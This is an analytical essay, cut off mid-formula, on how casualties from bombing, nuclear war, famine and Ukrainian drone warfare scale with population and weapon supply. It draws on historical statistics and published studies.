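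Part of that error came from assuming that the bombs would land where people lived. The Air Ministry thought a squadron of 27 aircraft could drop 40 tons of bombs inside a square a quarter of a mile on each side. In night raids on large British cities, a ton of bombs caused 15 to 20 casualties, of whom four or five died. The average for the whole country was about four casualties per ton, probably because many bombs fell on fields and small towns.

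Even for large cities, the multiplier was about three times too high. Titmuss lists several faults in the original sample. Two raids accounted for more than 40% of the casualties, and a disaster at a printing works killed 38 people and injured 85. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, and a rush to a shelter caused another 28. The official history of the air war also put the tonnage of bombs at about 24.5 instead of 21. If we exclude the casualties from the shells and the rush and use the higher tonnage, the sample gives about 38 casualties per ton.

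Better evidence existed before the war. German raids on all of Britain in the First World War had caused about 16 casualties per ton of bombs. By mid-1939 the Home Office also had figures for almost all the bombing of Barcelona, which had caused 17.2 casualties per ton. Both rates are close to what large British cities later suffered, but the planners kept using rates from the worst raids.

### Lethal area and density

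To see how the toll depends on population, we can work out how many people one bomb kills. Suppose it kills a share p(r) of the people at a distance r from where it lands. A thin ring at that distance, with a width of dr, has an area of 2πr × dr. If D people live on each unit of area, the ring contains D × 2πr × dr people, and the bomb kills the share p(r) of them. Adding up all the rings gives

deaths per bomb = D × A, where A = ∫ p(r) × 2πr dr

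A is the bomb's lethal area. It is the size of a patch of ground that would give the same death toll if everyone inside it died and everyone outside it survived. For B bombs that land far enough apart, the expected toll is

toll = B × A × D

In the earlier formula for capacity-limited harm, B is the capacity C, and A × D is k, the number of deaths per unit of capacity. The city's total population does not appear in it.

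British wartime researchers used the same reasoning to compare weapons that had fallen on different places. They calculated "standardised" casualty rates, the number of people a bomb would have hit at one fixed population density. *A comparison of the numbers of casualties caused by German bombs*, by Blake, Douglas, the zoologist Solly Zuckerman and others, gave separate rates for people in the open, in houses and in Anderson shelters, the small steel shelters that families put up in their gardens. A one-page note, *Expectation of casualties*, applied the standardised rate to the London borough of Lewisham to predict how many people each bomb would kill.

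The British Mission to Japan, which studied the effects of the atomic bombs, put the standard density at about 45 people per acre, the density of the central London boroughs and the larger British cities. At this density a German V2 rocket killed about 15 people, so its lethal area was 15/45 of an acre, or a third.

Suppose 300 such rockets hit a city of 900,000 people. The table shows the toll for that city and for two cities with twice the population.

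| City | Acres | People per acre | Population | Deaths | Share killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20,000 | 45 | 900,000 | 4,500 | 0.5% |
| Twice the area | 40,000 | 45 | 1.8 million | 4,500 | 0.25% |
| Twice the density | 20,000 | 90 | 1.8 million | 9,000 | 0.5% |

Alpha is 0 if a city's population doubles because its area doubles, and 1 if it doubles because its density doubles. Cities usually grow in both ways. If density rises with the square root of population, alpha is 0.5, and doubling the population raises the toll by about 41%.

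These results assume that every rocket hits the city. London was the main target of the V2 attack on Britain, but only 518 of the 1,054 rockets that hit land in Britain fell in the London region. When a weapon scatters over an area wider than its target, a city with twice the area takes about twice as many hits, so the toll doubles even if the population density is the same. An alpha of 0 therefore requires a weapon accurate enough to hit the smaller city.

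The formula also fails when so many bombs fall that their lethal areas overlap, because a second bomb can't kill the same people again. London was far from that point. Four or five deaths per ton at 45 people per acre imply a lethal area of about a tenth of an acre per ton, so 10,000 tons would cover about 1,000 of the London region's 480,000 acres.

### Checking the formula against the Blitz

We can test these predictions with the Blitz, the raids on British cities from 1940 to 1941. About 9 million people lived in the London region. *Note on the sociological effect of the air raids* (Zuckerman and Bernal, 1942) puts Birmingham's deaths from all raids at 2,000, or 0.2% of its population, which implies a population of about a million. Bombs killed 3.7 people per ton in London and 4.2 in Birmingham. If deaths per ton had grown in proportion to population, London's figure would have been about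 38. Titmuss reports that Coventry, a much smaller city, had a rate very similar to Birmingham's.

Bombs caused far more casualties in densely populated areas. In the first five months of 1941, a ton of bombs caused 2.9 casualties in parts of the London region with fewer than five people per acre, and about 20 where there were more than 40. The crowded districts had at least eight times the density and about seven times the casualty rate. Casualties rose slightly less than in proportion to density, perhaps because homes in thinly populated districts stood in clusters and bombs often fell near them.

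A resident's risk depended on how heavily their street was bombed, not on how many neighbours they had. Dividing the toll by the population leaves the number of bombs per acre multiplied by the lethal area. During the main raids, casualties per 1,000 people in the outer boroughs of the County of London, such as Wandsworth and Hampstead, were about a third of those in central boroughs such as Bermondsey, so moving even a few miles out of the centre made people much safer.

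Evacuation lowered D in the formula and shelters lowered A. The planners had expected people to flee but did not allow for it in the multiplier. In 1934 Winston Churchill told Parliament that continuous bombing would drive at least three or four million people out of London. If four million of the nine million had left, evenly from across the region, the average density would have fallen by 44% and the casualties per ton by about the same proportion. Titmuss objects to any fixed multiplier because people leave, die or go to hospital elsewhere as an attack continues, so later bombs fall on a thinner population.

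The damage to houses suggests how much shelter and evacuation helped. In the autumn of 1940, a ton of high explosive on a large city typically destroyed ten houses, home to about 35 people, and made another 25 houses temporarily uninhabitable, but killed only four or five people. Many residents must have been in shelters, in sturdier parts of the building or away from home. Between 1940 and 1943, day raids caused about 50% more casualties per ton than night raids, because more people were in the streets or gathered in factories and offices. But the forecasters had based their multiplier on night raids, so the German move to night bombing explains little of their error.

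A more careful method still left considerable uncertainty. In June 1940 the physicist J. D. Bernal and his colleague F. Garwood used new data on bomb damage to forecast the effects of a raid by 500 bombers on Coventry. A government book published in 1947 claimed that the actual raid matched their forecast exactly. Titmuss points out that the raid involved only 330 bombers and half the bombs that Bernal and Garwood had assumed. If the damage did match, each bomb did about twice as much harm as they had predicted.

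Some wartime deaths did depend on the total population. Titmuss counted nearly 6,500 extra accidental deaths among children and people over 65 in England and Wales in the early war years, about a tenth as many as the enemy killed directly. Old people fell on dark stairs, babies suffocated in crowded improvised beds, and children drowned in emergency water tanks. Accidental deaths among old people began to rise in 1939, before the heavy raids, which suggests the blackout was a cause. The blackout covered the whole country, so twice the population would probably have had about twice as many of these accidents, however many bombs fell.

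### The Tokyo raid of March 1945

On the night of 9–10 March 1945, American B-29 bombers attacked Tokyo with incendiary bombs in what was probably the deadliest air raid in history. *How the Atomic Bomb Works*, a chapter of the official US Strategic Bombing Survey's report on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, compares the raid with other attacks on Japanese cities. The deaths per ton in the table are calculated from the chapter's figures.

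| | Tokyo, 9–10 March | Average of 93 urban raids |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 279 | 173 |
| Tons of bombs | 1,667 | 1,129 |
| Square miles destroyed | 15.8 | 1.8 |
| Killed and missing | 83,600 | 1,850 |
| Deaths per ton | 50 | 1.6 |
| Deaths per square mile destroyed | 5,300 | 1,000 |

*Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Wellerstein, 2014) gives a range of 80,000 to more than 100,000 deaths. *American Fire Bombing and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory* (Selden, 2016) argues that the Survey's estimate is too low. The estimate relied on records from police and fire departments that the raid had overwhelmed. The police estimates did not mention missing people, and the records left out many people who died in the following weeks and months. A toll of 100,000 would mean 60 deaths per ton instead of 50.

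Either figure is more than ten times the Blitz's rate of four or five deaths per ton. Density accounts for much of the difference. The Survey gives a density of 130,000 people per square mile, or about 200 per acre, which is 4.5 times the British standard of 45. The rest of the difference implies that each ton had a lethal area about 2.5 times as large as in Britain. The Survey's density may describe only the most crowded districts. Wellerstein puts the population of the target area at 1.5 million, which would be about 95,000 people per square mile if the target area was the same size as the burned area. In that case, density and lethal area each explain a factor of a little over three.

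The Tokyo raid also killed about 30 times as many people per ton of bombs as the average raid on Japan in the Survey's table. Each ton destroyed about six times as much area, and about five times as many people died per square mile destroyed. The average raid on a Japanese city killed fewer people per ton than the Blitz did in large British cities. The Survey's *Summary Report* (1946) notes that casualties were comparatively low in many extremely destructive attacks.

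Wellerstein attributes the lower tolls of later raids to lower population densities and to more residents fleeing after Tokyo when they heard hundreds of bombers coming from far away. A reader commenting on his article adds that many cities had cut wide firebreaks, which also served as escape routes, and that American leaflets named cities on the target list. Deaths per ton therefore changed within a few months, even though the attackers used the same aircraft and similar bombs.

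### How fire spreads and where it stops

Fire is the part of a bombing raid that most resembles an epidemic, because one burning building can ignite its neighbours, and those can ignite others, without any more bombs. A raid with a fixed supply of bombs can therefore include a self-propagating stage.

In most raids this stage was short. According to a summary of wartime experience in *UK Government studies of nuclear terrorist attack on UK port*, a collection of official papers, fire usually destroyed no more than twice as many buildings as the bombs had set alight, unless a firestorm developed. In a firestorm, many separate fires merge and the rising hot air draws in strong winds.

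If the spread of fire between buildings doubles the damage, then R, the average number of other buildings that each burning building ignites, is 0.5. Because R is below 1, each chain of fires dies out early whatever the size of the city, as an outbreak does when a disease's R0 is below 1, so alpha does not change.

Conditions in Tokyo were far more favorable to fire. *Perdition*, an article on the Tokyo raids, describes gale-force winds that fanned the flames after bombers scattered incendiaries from 5,000 to 8,000 feet. Tokyo also had little firefighting equipment. Selden cites an account that the city had three aerial-ladder trucks, only one of which worked in 1945.

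Once R is above 1, the fire keeps growing until it runs out of buildings within reach, the wind drops, or it meets a river or a wide firebreak. Suppose rivers and wide roads divide a city into 100 districts, and a raid sets 20 of them on fire. If the city gains another 100 districts of the same kind, the same raid still burns 20, so alpha is 0 even though the fire spread by itself within each district. If the city instead grows without gaps between its buildings, a fire can reach some of the new districts and alpha rises above 0.

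Wellerstein estimates that Tokyo had about 5 million residents, of whom 1.5 million lived in the area the bombers targeted. Another million people in distant suburbs would probably not have added much to the death toll. In smaller cities, the size of the city could limit how much burned. The Survey found that bombing destroyed 99% of Toyama's built-up area, according to a passage quoted in *Ghost Metropolis*, a history of Los Angeles. If Toyama had been larger, more of it could have burned.

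A city fire also differs from an epidemic because people can run from it and do not carry it with them. Influenza spread along travel routes, so someone who fled an infected town could start an outbreak in the next one. In Tokyo, no more than 7% of the people in the target area died, by Wellerstein's estimate, although the fires destroyed most of their homes. The British Mission to Japan reports that fire was rarely a major cause of casualties in conventional raids, with Hamburg and Tokyo among the exceptions.

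### Whether a larger enemy builds more bombers

So far we have held the number of bombs fixed. A more populous enemy might build and crew more bombers, just as larger populations tend to raise larger armies. But the relevant population would then be the attacker's. If Germany had twice as many people and built twice as many bombers, London's expected toll would double even if London's population stayed the same.

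Population was a poor guide to air power in the Second World War. Germany had about 80 million people in 1939 and built roughly 120,000 aircraft during the war, or about 1.5 per 1,000 people. Britain had about 48 million people and built roughly 130,000, or about 2.7 per 1,000. These totals include fighters and trainers as well as bombers, so they measure bombing capacity only loosely.

Bombing capacity could also change much faster than population. Between 1934 and 1937 the Air Staff raised its estimate of what Germany could drop in a day from 150 to 644 tons of bombs, because Germany was rearming quickly. British officials based such estimates on the enemy's air strength, its rate of aircraft production and Britain's own defences.

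Rescaling a past raid's death toll by world population assumes, without checking, that the attacker's air power grows with population. The world has about 3.5 times as many people as it did during the war, so rescaling would turn 100,000 deaths in Tokyo into 350,000. The same 279 aircraft could kill that many only if people lived 3.5 times as densely in the target area, or if each ton of bombs had a much larger lethal area.

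## Nuclear war and the famine after it

A nuclear war could kill people through explosions and through famine, and population would affect the two death tolls differently. The number of warheads limits the deaths from the explosions, as the number of bombs did in 1945. Smoke from the burning cities could then cool the planet and ruin harvests. Deaths from hunger would depend on how many people the remaining food had to feed, including many in countries that no warhead hit.

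### Deaths from the explosions

In *Atmospheric effects and societal consequences of regional scale nuclear conflicts* (2007), Toon, Turco and colleagues estimated how many people a 15-kiloton bomb, about as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, would kill in a modern city. A kiloton is the explosive energy of a thousand tons of TNT. They fitted a curve to the Hiroshima deaths in which the share of people killed at a distance of r kilometres is e^(−r² / (2 × 1.15²)). By the formula from the previous section, the lethal area is 2π × 1.15², or about 8.3 square kilometres.

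One study simulated the same nuclear bomb exploding over the most crowded part of each of 13 countries. The estimated death toll was 760,000 in China, 612,000 in Egypt, 571,000 in India, 206,000 in the United States and 126,000 in the United Kingdom. India had roughly 15 times as many people as Egypt, but Egypt's toll was slightly higher because its most crowded district was denser.

These estimates assume that nobody evacuates or shelters, and that modern buildings would fare like those in Hiroshima. Using another count of the Hiroshima deaths would lower the estimates by about 30%. Toon and colleagues think the choice of targets and weapons matters more than either.

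A larger warhead kills more people in total but usually fewer per kiloton. *Nuclear war between Israel and Iran* estimates that a 50-kiloton weapon over the Iranian city of Karaj would kill roughly twice as many people as a 15-kiloton one, although its yield is 3.3 times as high. This is probably because the wider circle of destruction extends beyond the crowded centre.

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the world had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and missile and aircraft units had 4,012 of those ready to use. The United States and Russia held 83% of the stockpiled warheads. China had about 620, and Vision IAS's *Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) Yearbook 2026 Released* (2026) gives 190 for India and 170 for Pakistan.

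The number of nuclear warheads does not scale with population. India has about as many people as China but less than a third as many warheads. The world total peaked at about 70,000 warheads in 1986 and has since fallen by more than four fifths, while the world's population has grown by about two thirds.

### Why later warheads kill fewer people

An attacker who wants to kill as many people as possible hits the most crowded places first, so later warheads kill fewer people. Suppose a country has 10 cities where one warhead would kill 500,000 people each, and 90 towns where one would kill 50,000 each. Suppose also that a second warhead on the same place would cause no more deaths. The table compares this country with one that has twice as many such cities and towns.

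| Warheads | Deaths, original country | Deaths, country twice as large | alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 million | 5 million | 0 |
| 100 | 9.5 million | 14 million | 0.56 |
| 200 | 9.5 million | 19 million | 1 |

As in the earlier shell example, weapons limit the toll in the first row and population limits it in the last. In the middle row, the larger country has ten more large cities to hit, but the attacker has no warheads left for most of that country's towns.

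*Environmental consequences of nuclear war* (Toon, Robock and Turco, 2008) modelled this kind of attack with 100-kiloton warheads. The 144 warheads on one American submarine would kill or injure 119 million people in Chinese cities, or about 830,000 per warhead. A war in which the United States and Russia used 4,400 warheads against several countries would kill or injure 770 million, or 175,000 per warhead.

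After a thousand warheads had struck the United States, the next target would have fewer than 550 people per square kilometre. Each warhead burns about 87 square kilometres, so the next one would burn an area with fewer than 48,000 people. A much smaller 15-kiloton bomb would kill more than four times that number in the most crowded American district.

*Rapidly expanding nuclear arsenals in Pakistan and India* (Toon, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) estimates that 50 million to 125 million people would die directly if the two countries used 250 weapons on each other's cities. The range depends largely on the weapons' yield.

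### From burning cities to smaller harvests

The second toll begins when a nuclear explosion ignites buildings over a wide area, which can cause a firestorm like those in Hamburg and Tokyo. In the 2008 model by Toon and colleagues, the fires produce about 180 kilograms of soot per resident of the burned area, plus 130 tonnes per square kilometre, not counting soot washed out by rain. A hundred Hiroshima-sized bombs, each burning 13 square kilometres with 20,000 people per square kilometre, would therefore produce nearly 5 million tonnes of soot.

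The amount of soot also grows more slowly than the number of warheads. In an attack with 2,000 warheads, the first 510 would produce half the soot if the target were China, and the first 661 if it were the United States. Halving an arsenal would therefore reduce the soot from such an attack by much less than half.

The effect on the climate depends on how high the soot rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain removes it within days or weeks. The stratosphere, the layer above the clouds, has no rain, so soot that reaches it can stay for years and spread around the globe, as *Public health and nuclear winter* explains. Sunlight also heats the dark particles, which lifts them higher. In the 2008 simulations, the soot took about five years to fall to 37% of its original amount, compared with about one year in the models of the 1980s.

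Less sunlight then reaches the ground, which cools the land and reduces rainfall. In the 2008 model, 5 million tonnes of soot cut rainfall in the Asian monsoon region by 40%. Lasting cooling of this kind is called a nuclear winter.

In a 2022 study in *Nature Food*, Lili Xia and colleagues fed the results of a climate model into models of crops and fisheries to estimate the effect on food supplies. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the average temperature over farmland fell by up to 1.5 °C and the world's crops provided 7% fewer calories over the first five years. With 150 million tonnes, the temperature fell by up to 14.8 °C and crop calories fell by around 90% after three to four years.

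### The famine estimates

Xia and colleagues estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. The article *Extinction of the human species* cites both figures. The table shows the six scenarios from Xia's study. The first five are wars between India and Pakistan, and the last includes attacks on China, Japan and several European countries as well as the United States and Russia. The deaths per warhead are calculated from the study's figures.

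| Soot, million tonnes | Warheads and yield | Direct deaths | Direct deaths per warhead | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 × 15 kt | 27 million | 270,000 | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 × 15 kt | 52 million | 208,000 | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 × 50 kt | 97 million | 388,000 | 1.43 billion |
| 37 | 250 × 100 kt | 127 million | 508,000 | 2.08 billion |
| 47 | 500 × 100 kt | 164 million | 328,000 | 2.51 billion |
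| 150 | 4,400 × 100 kt | 360 million | 82,000 | 5.34 billion |

Doubling the number of 100-kiloton warheads from 250 to 500 raises direct deaths by only 29%. In the larger wars, about 15 times as many people go without food as die in the explosions.

The last column rests on several assumptions. All international trade in food stops, and people eat all their stored food in the first year. They also eat half of the grain normally fed to livestock, and the animals get the rest. Each country gives as many people as possible 1,911 calories a day and gives everyone else nothing. The calculation starts from the 6.7 billion people who lived in the studied countries in 2010 and does not subtract those killed in the war.

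The estimates depend heavily on the assumption that trade ends. If trade ended without a nuclear war, countries would be unable to feed about 5% of the world's people, or roughly 350 million, on normal diets. That is more than the 255 million in the smallest war scenario, where people eat some of the grain normally fed to livestock. Much of the hunger in that scenario could therefore come from the end of trade rather than the soot.

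Sharing could also prevent most of the deaths in the larger wars. Even with 47 million tonnes of soot, there would be enough food for everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared food evenly across the world. Xia and colleagues think such sharing is unlikely. With 150 million tonnes of soot and no trade, about 5.1 billion people would be without food even if households wasted none.

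Damage to the ozone layer would cause further deaths by letting in more ultraviolet light. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) estimates more than 75,000 extra deaths in some cases, which is much smaller than either of the other tolls.

### How famine deaths grow with population

A simplified calculation shows how the famine toll could depend on population. Suppose the surviving harvest can feed a fixed number of people, F, and everyone else starves. In a world of N people, where N is larger than F, the toll is

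deaths = N − F

Each extra person then means one extra death, because the food still feeds only F people. If F is 3 billion, 1 billion people die in a world of 4 billion, and 5 billion die in a world of 8 billion. Doubling the population multiplies the toll by five, whereas rescaling would only double it.

The exponent alpha is the percentage by which deaths rise when the population rises by 1%. In a world of 8 billion, 1% is 80 million people. All of them add to the 5 billion deaths, which is an increase of 1.6%, so alpha is 1.6. In general,

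alpha = N / (N − F)

Alpha would be 4 in a world of 4 billion people, and it would approach 1 as the population became very large. Alpha is highest when the harvest falls just short of feeding everyone, because the death toll is then small and a few extra people raise it by a large percentage.

This is an illustration and not a forecast, and its weakest assumption is that F stays fixed. More people can farm more land and hold larger stocks of food. The world's population doubled from 4 billion to 8 billion between 1974 and 2022, and food production more than doubled. If F grows as N^c, the exponent becomes

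alpha = (N − c × F) / (N − F)

With N at 8 billion and F at 3 billion, alpha is 1.6 if c is 0, 1.3 if c is 0.5, and 1 if c is 1. A c of 1 is probably closest to the models Xia and colleagues used, because those models reduce each country's harvest by a percentage. A fixed F, where c is 0, would fit better if the extra food came from land that became too cold to farm, or depended on fertiliser and fuel that the war had cut off.

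Population growth in the targeted cities could also raise alpha. In the 2008 soot formula, doubling the density of a district with 20,000 people per square kilometre increases the soot from burning it by 97%. The same warheads would then reduce harvests more, and there would be more people to feed.

The death toll also depends on where the extra people live. If trade stops, each country has its own N and F. Adding a million people to a country with a food surplus might cause no deaths, while adding them to one that already lacks food could cause a million.

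The available warheads therefore limit how many people a nuclear war kills directly, but deaths from the famine that follows can grow in proportion to population or faster. Hunger does not spread from person to person, so a scaling exponent of 1 or more does not show that a harm is self-propagating.

### The dispute over soot

Scientists disagree about how much soot would form and how much of it would reach the stratosphere. *Extinction of the human species* contrasts the estimates by Xia and colleagues with work by Jon Reisner and colleagues, who predicted less soot, less spread and milder effects. Alan Robock, a co-author of the famine study, and others replied that Reisner's team had simulated an area with too little fuel to produce a firestorm.

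Xia and colleagues also point to recent wildfires in Canada and Australia, whose smoke absorbed sunlight, rose high into the stratosphere and stayed there for months. This supports the claim that soot rises by itself once it is high enough. But those fires put at most 0.02 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, 1/250 of the amount in the smallest war scenario, and they burned forests instead of cities.

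The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested, did not settle the dispute. Its committee ran no models of its own. It found large uncertainties about how much fuel modern cities contain, how fires would spread through rubble, how high the smoke would rise and how much of it rain would remove. Past city fires may be a poor guide, because building materials and fire safety have changed. How people and economies would respond is also uncertain.

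The committee also questioned the size of the wars in earlier studies. It judged that countries would more likely use about half their arsenals than all of them. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half of the 4,400 in the largest famine scenario. At the report's launch, the committee urged researchers to pay less attention to extreme cases, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

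A smaller war might not produce much less soot, because the first few hundred warheads on cities produce so much of it. Even an attack on military sites could burn cities, since many of these sites are in or near them. Toon and colleagues cite a 1980s study of an attack on 3,030 military and industrial targets in the United States, which would have destroyed half of the country's urban area without aiming at cities. They estimate that this attack would produce about 21 million tonnes of soot, compared with 28 million for 1,000 smaller warheads aimed at cities. The earlier study assumed 15 times as much explosive power, though, so today's smaller warheads might burn less around the same targets.

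The famine estimate depends heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere. If only a tenth of the expected soot got there in the 47-million-tonne war, the climate would be more like that of the 5-million-tonne scenario. The number of people without food might then fall from about 2.5 billion to a few hundred million, while the 164 million direct deaths would stay the same.

### Growing food in the cold

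Farmers and governments could raise F after a war. Xia and colleagues did not model a switch to hardier crops, new greenhouses, or foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms and protein grown from microbes. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* examines whether such foods could provide balanced diets with 150 million tonnes of soot in the atmosphere. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply* describes how New Zealand could feed itself with frost-resistant crops if all its trade stopped.

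In the illustration above, raising F from 3 billion to 5 billion would cut deaths from 5 billion to 3 billion, even though alpha would rise from 1.6 to 2.7. But Xia and colleagues doubt that all the necessary changes could happen in time to help in the second year. The new foods would also depend on factories, energy and transport, and it is hard to predict how much of this infrastructure would still work after a war.

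## Artillery and drones in Ukraine

Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the harm each side could do has depended heavily on weapons production and supply. Ukraine ran short of artillery shells and turned to small attack drones, raising its output from a few thousand a year to several million. Population growth played no part in that increase. Most of the drones still need a human pilot, but AI could remove that need, leaving manufacturing as the main limit.

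### Shells fired and shells made

Russia started the war with up to 20 million shells, rockets and mortar rounds in storage, according to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia expands large-calibre ammunition production and stockpiles for potential future conflicts*. It used most of them in two years and then had to ration its fire. Ukraine first ran short in April 2022, as Kyiv Post reports, and its shortage was worse than Russia's.

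| Date | Russian rounds per day | Ukrainian rounds per day |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2022 | up to 60,000 | no matching estimate |
| July 2022 | 20,000 | 6,000 |
| March 2024 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The first row is the Estonian estimate. Green News takes the July figures from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. The last row comes from UBN's *Russia produces 200% more artillery shells than the US and EU combined* (2024).

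In March 2023 Ukraine's defence minister said the army needed 356,400 shells a month, or about 11,800 a day, according to Defense One (2024). A year later it was firing about a sixth of that. The United States and its European allies expected to make 1.3 million howitzer shells in 2024, about 3,600 a day, which would have met less than a third of the need even if every shell had gone to Ukraine. Another $60 billion of American aid was held up in Congress. Modern War Institute's *The Industrial Window of War* puts Ukraine's fire at 2,000 to 7,000 rounds a day and calls it "highly sensitive to supply".

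The shell shortage's effect on casualties is harder to determine. Ukrainian gunners chose their targets more carefully and used fewer shells on each, so Russian losses probably fell less than the rate of fire did. Drones were also taking over some of the artillery's work by then.

Russia made about 7 million artillery rounds in 2025, more than seventeen times as many as in 2021. It has also imported 5 to 7 million rounds from Iran and North Korea since 2023. By Ukrainian estimates, North Korean ammunition made up about half of what Russia fired at the front in late 2025.

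All these figures are uncertain. Officials quoted by the Conflict Intelligence Team put Russia's 2024 output at 2 to 2.3 million rounds, while an Estonian study that also counted refurbished ammunition forecast up to 4.5 million. Estimates of daily fire differ even more. *The Return of Industrial Warfare* (Vershinin, 2022) estimated only 7,176 rounds a day, based on the fire missions reported by Russia's defence ministry and excluding allied units in the Donbas.

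At the other extreme, Ukraine's army counted more than 44,000 Russian rounds a day in August 2024 and 27,000 a day in the first half of 2025 (Polonska, 2025, *Russia uses 27,000 artillery shells daily against Ukrainian Defense Forces*). The Estonian service puts the usual rate at 10,000 to 15,000. Firing 27,000 a day for a year would take nearly 10 million rounds, more than Russia made in 2025, although imports could have covered much of the gap.

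### The turn to small drones

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft whose pilot wears goggles that show the view from its camera. Most carry an explosive charge and fly into their target. According to Ukraine's security council, quoted in *Ukraine is capable of producing 8 million FPV drones per year* (2026), FPV drones appeared at the front in 2023 because artillery ammunition was short.

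| Year | Drones of all types made in Ukraine | FPV drones |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | about 5,000 | no separate figure |
| 2024 | about 2.2 million | about 1.2 million delivered |
| 2025 | about 4 million | about 3 million delivered |
| 2026 | 5 to 6 million forecast | 8 to 9 million planned |

The 2022 figure comes from Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army. The 2024 total comes from *Game of drones* (2025), a report by OSW, a Warsaw research institute. That report gives no count for 2023, but the value of Ukraine's drone sales rose by about two thirds that year. The delivery figures follow from Zadorozhnyy's *Ukraine on track to receive total of 3 million FPV drones* (2025).

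The two figures for 2026 conflict. The lower is an analysts' forecast in TechRadar's *L’Ukraine affiche une ambition gigantesque*, and the higher comes from a Ukrainian serviceman interviewed for UA.News' *Ukraine could produce up to 9 million FPV drones this year* (2026). The higher figure fits better with the defence ministry's statement in October 2026 that it had received almost 3.7 times as many drones as in the same period of 2025 (Kyiv Independent, *Ukraine's drone production jumps 370% in 2026, says defense ministry*, 2026). The Institute for the Study of War estimates that Russia made about 2 million FPV drones in 2025.

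### Casualties and hits per drone

Drones now probably cause most of the casualties on both sides. Latvian intelligence puts their share of the killed and injured at 70 to 80%, according to AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026). The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine’s Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) attributes 60% of Russian losses to FPV drones alone. The two figures are compatible because the first covers all drones, including those that drop grenades or fly long distances.

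The total number of casualties is less certain. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence claims in *The Defence Forces of Ukraine have hit more than 800,000 enemy targets* (2026) that drones killed or seriously wounded about 167,000 Russian soldiers between January and mid-June 2026. Units must confirm each strike, but they earn points for it that they can spend on more drones, which gives them an incentive to overcount. The ministry also belongs to one side's government, and it does not separate the dead from the wounded.

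A drone hit does not always add a casualty. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, Jajcay (2025) describes six months on a Ukrainian drone team that flew mostly against targets a mortar or another drone had already struck. If both weapons are credited with the same target, the drones' share of casualties overstates their effect.

Ukraine recorded 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores*. That is about 27 hits for every 100 of the 3 million FPV drones delivered. The rate per FPV drone was probably lower, because the total includes strikes by reusable bomber drones. But the rate per launch could be higher, because some of the 3 million were still in storage at the end of the year.

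Jajcay's records show 43 hits per 100 flights, or 20 to 30 if we include missions his team had to refuse because of weather, faults or jamming. OSW estimates that 60 to 80% of FPV drone strikes fail to destroy their target.

### What limited the drones

The harm piloted drones can do depends on the supply of airframes and components, the number of trained pilots, the radio links and the number of targets in view. The factor that limited harm most seems to have changed during the war, and it differed between parts of the front.

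At first there were too few drones. Even in 2025, OSW estimated that a brigade used several hundred FPV drones a month but needed about 2,500. With enough drones, such a brigade could have made several times as many attacks against the same enemy force.

By 2024, radio links were often a tighter limit than the number of drones. Jamming may have stopped up to 75% of all drones that year, and enemy jammers brought down 31% of the flights Jajcay recorded. In busy sectors, as many as a dozen teams shared a handful of frequencies, and a team sometimes waited half an hour for a free one. Adding drones there would mostly have made the wait longer.

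Both armies then turned to drones that trail a fibre-optic cable and so cannot be jammed. The supply of cable limited their use. Cable was chronically scarce in Ukraine in 2025, and about 90% of the fibre on the market came from China. A drone with ten kilometres of cable also cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one.

Drone pilots have been scarce throughout the war. The basic course takes about five weeks, becoming skilled can take months, and each pilot flies one drone at a time. By 2026, with deliveries rising fast, soldiers were asking manufacturers for ways to let one person control several drones, according to *Тотальна війна дронів*, a Ukrainian news report by Focus.

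The number of targets in view may also have become a limit on deaths. Russian assault groups used to number in the dozens but now often consist of a few people, according to UA.News. Shells, like bombs, kill fewer people when their targets spread out. Spreading out gives less protection against drones, which can chase a single soldier, but each drone then kills only one or two people.

Recent strike counts suggest that supply still matters a great deal. Monthly hits rose from 105,800 in January 2026 to 200,218 in June, and drone contracts in those six months were worth twice as much as those a year earlier, according to Kyiv Independent (2026). Some of the rise may be seasonal, since few FPV drones have night vision and winter nights in Ukraine last about 14 hours.

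June's hits were 2.9 times the monthly average for 2025, while deliveries by October were up 3.7 times. That gap might mean a shortage of pilots or targets had started to limit hits, but the periods do not match well enough to be sure.

### What onboard AI guidance changes

With onboard guidance, a pilot flies the drone towards a target and marks it on the screen. Software then tracks the target through the camera and steers the drone for the last few hundred metres. The drone needs no radio signal during this stage, so jamming at the target no longer stops the attack.

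*Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the success rate at 10 to 20% without such guidance and 70 to 80% with it. A team that used to need eight or nine drones per target could then need only one or two, so the same stock of drones would hit several times as many targets.

The gain may be smaller than that. The figures come from interviews with soldiers and manufacturers, and a "hit" can mean landing within a reasonable distance of the target. A 75% hit rate would be an improvement of about three quarters over the 43% that Jajcay's team achieved by hand. OSW also warned in 2025 that the software could not yet reliably steer a drone to a tank's weak point.

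Guidance also makes pilots easier to replace. CSIS found that people could learn to use these systems in 30 minutes to a day. That greatly increases the number of possible operators, but each still has to take a drone to its target.

The larger change would come if the drone could also find and choose its own target. We can write the number of drones an attacker can launch as

launches = min(S, P × r)

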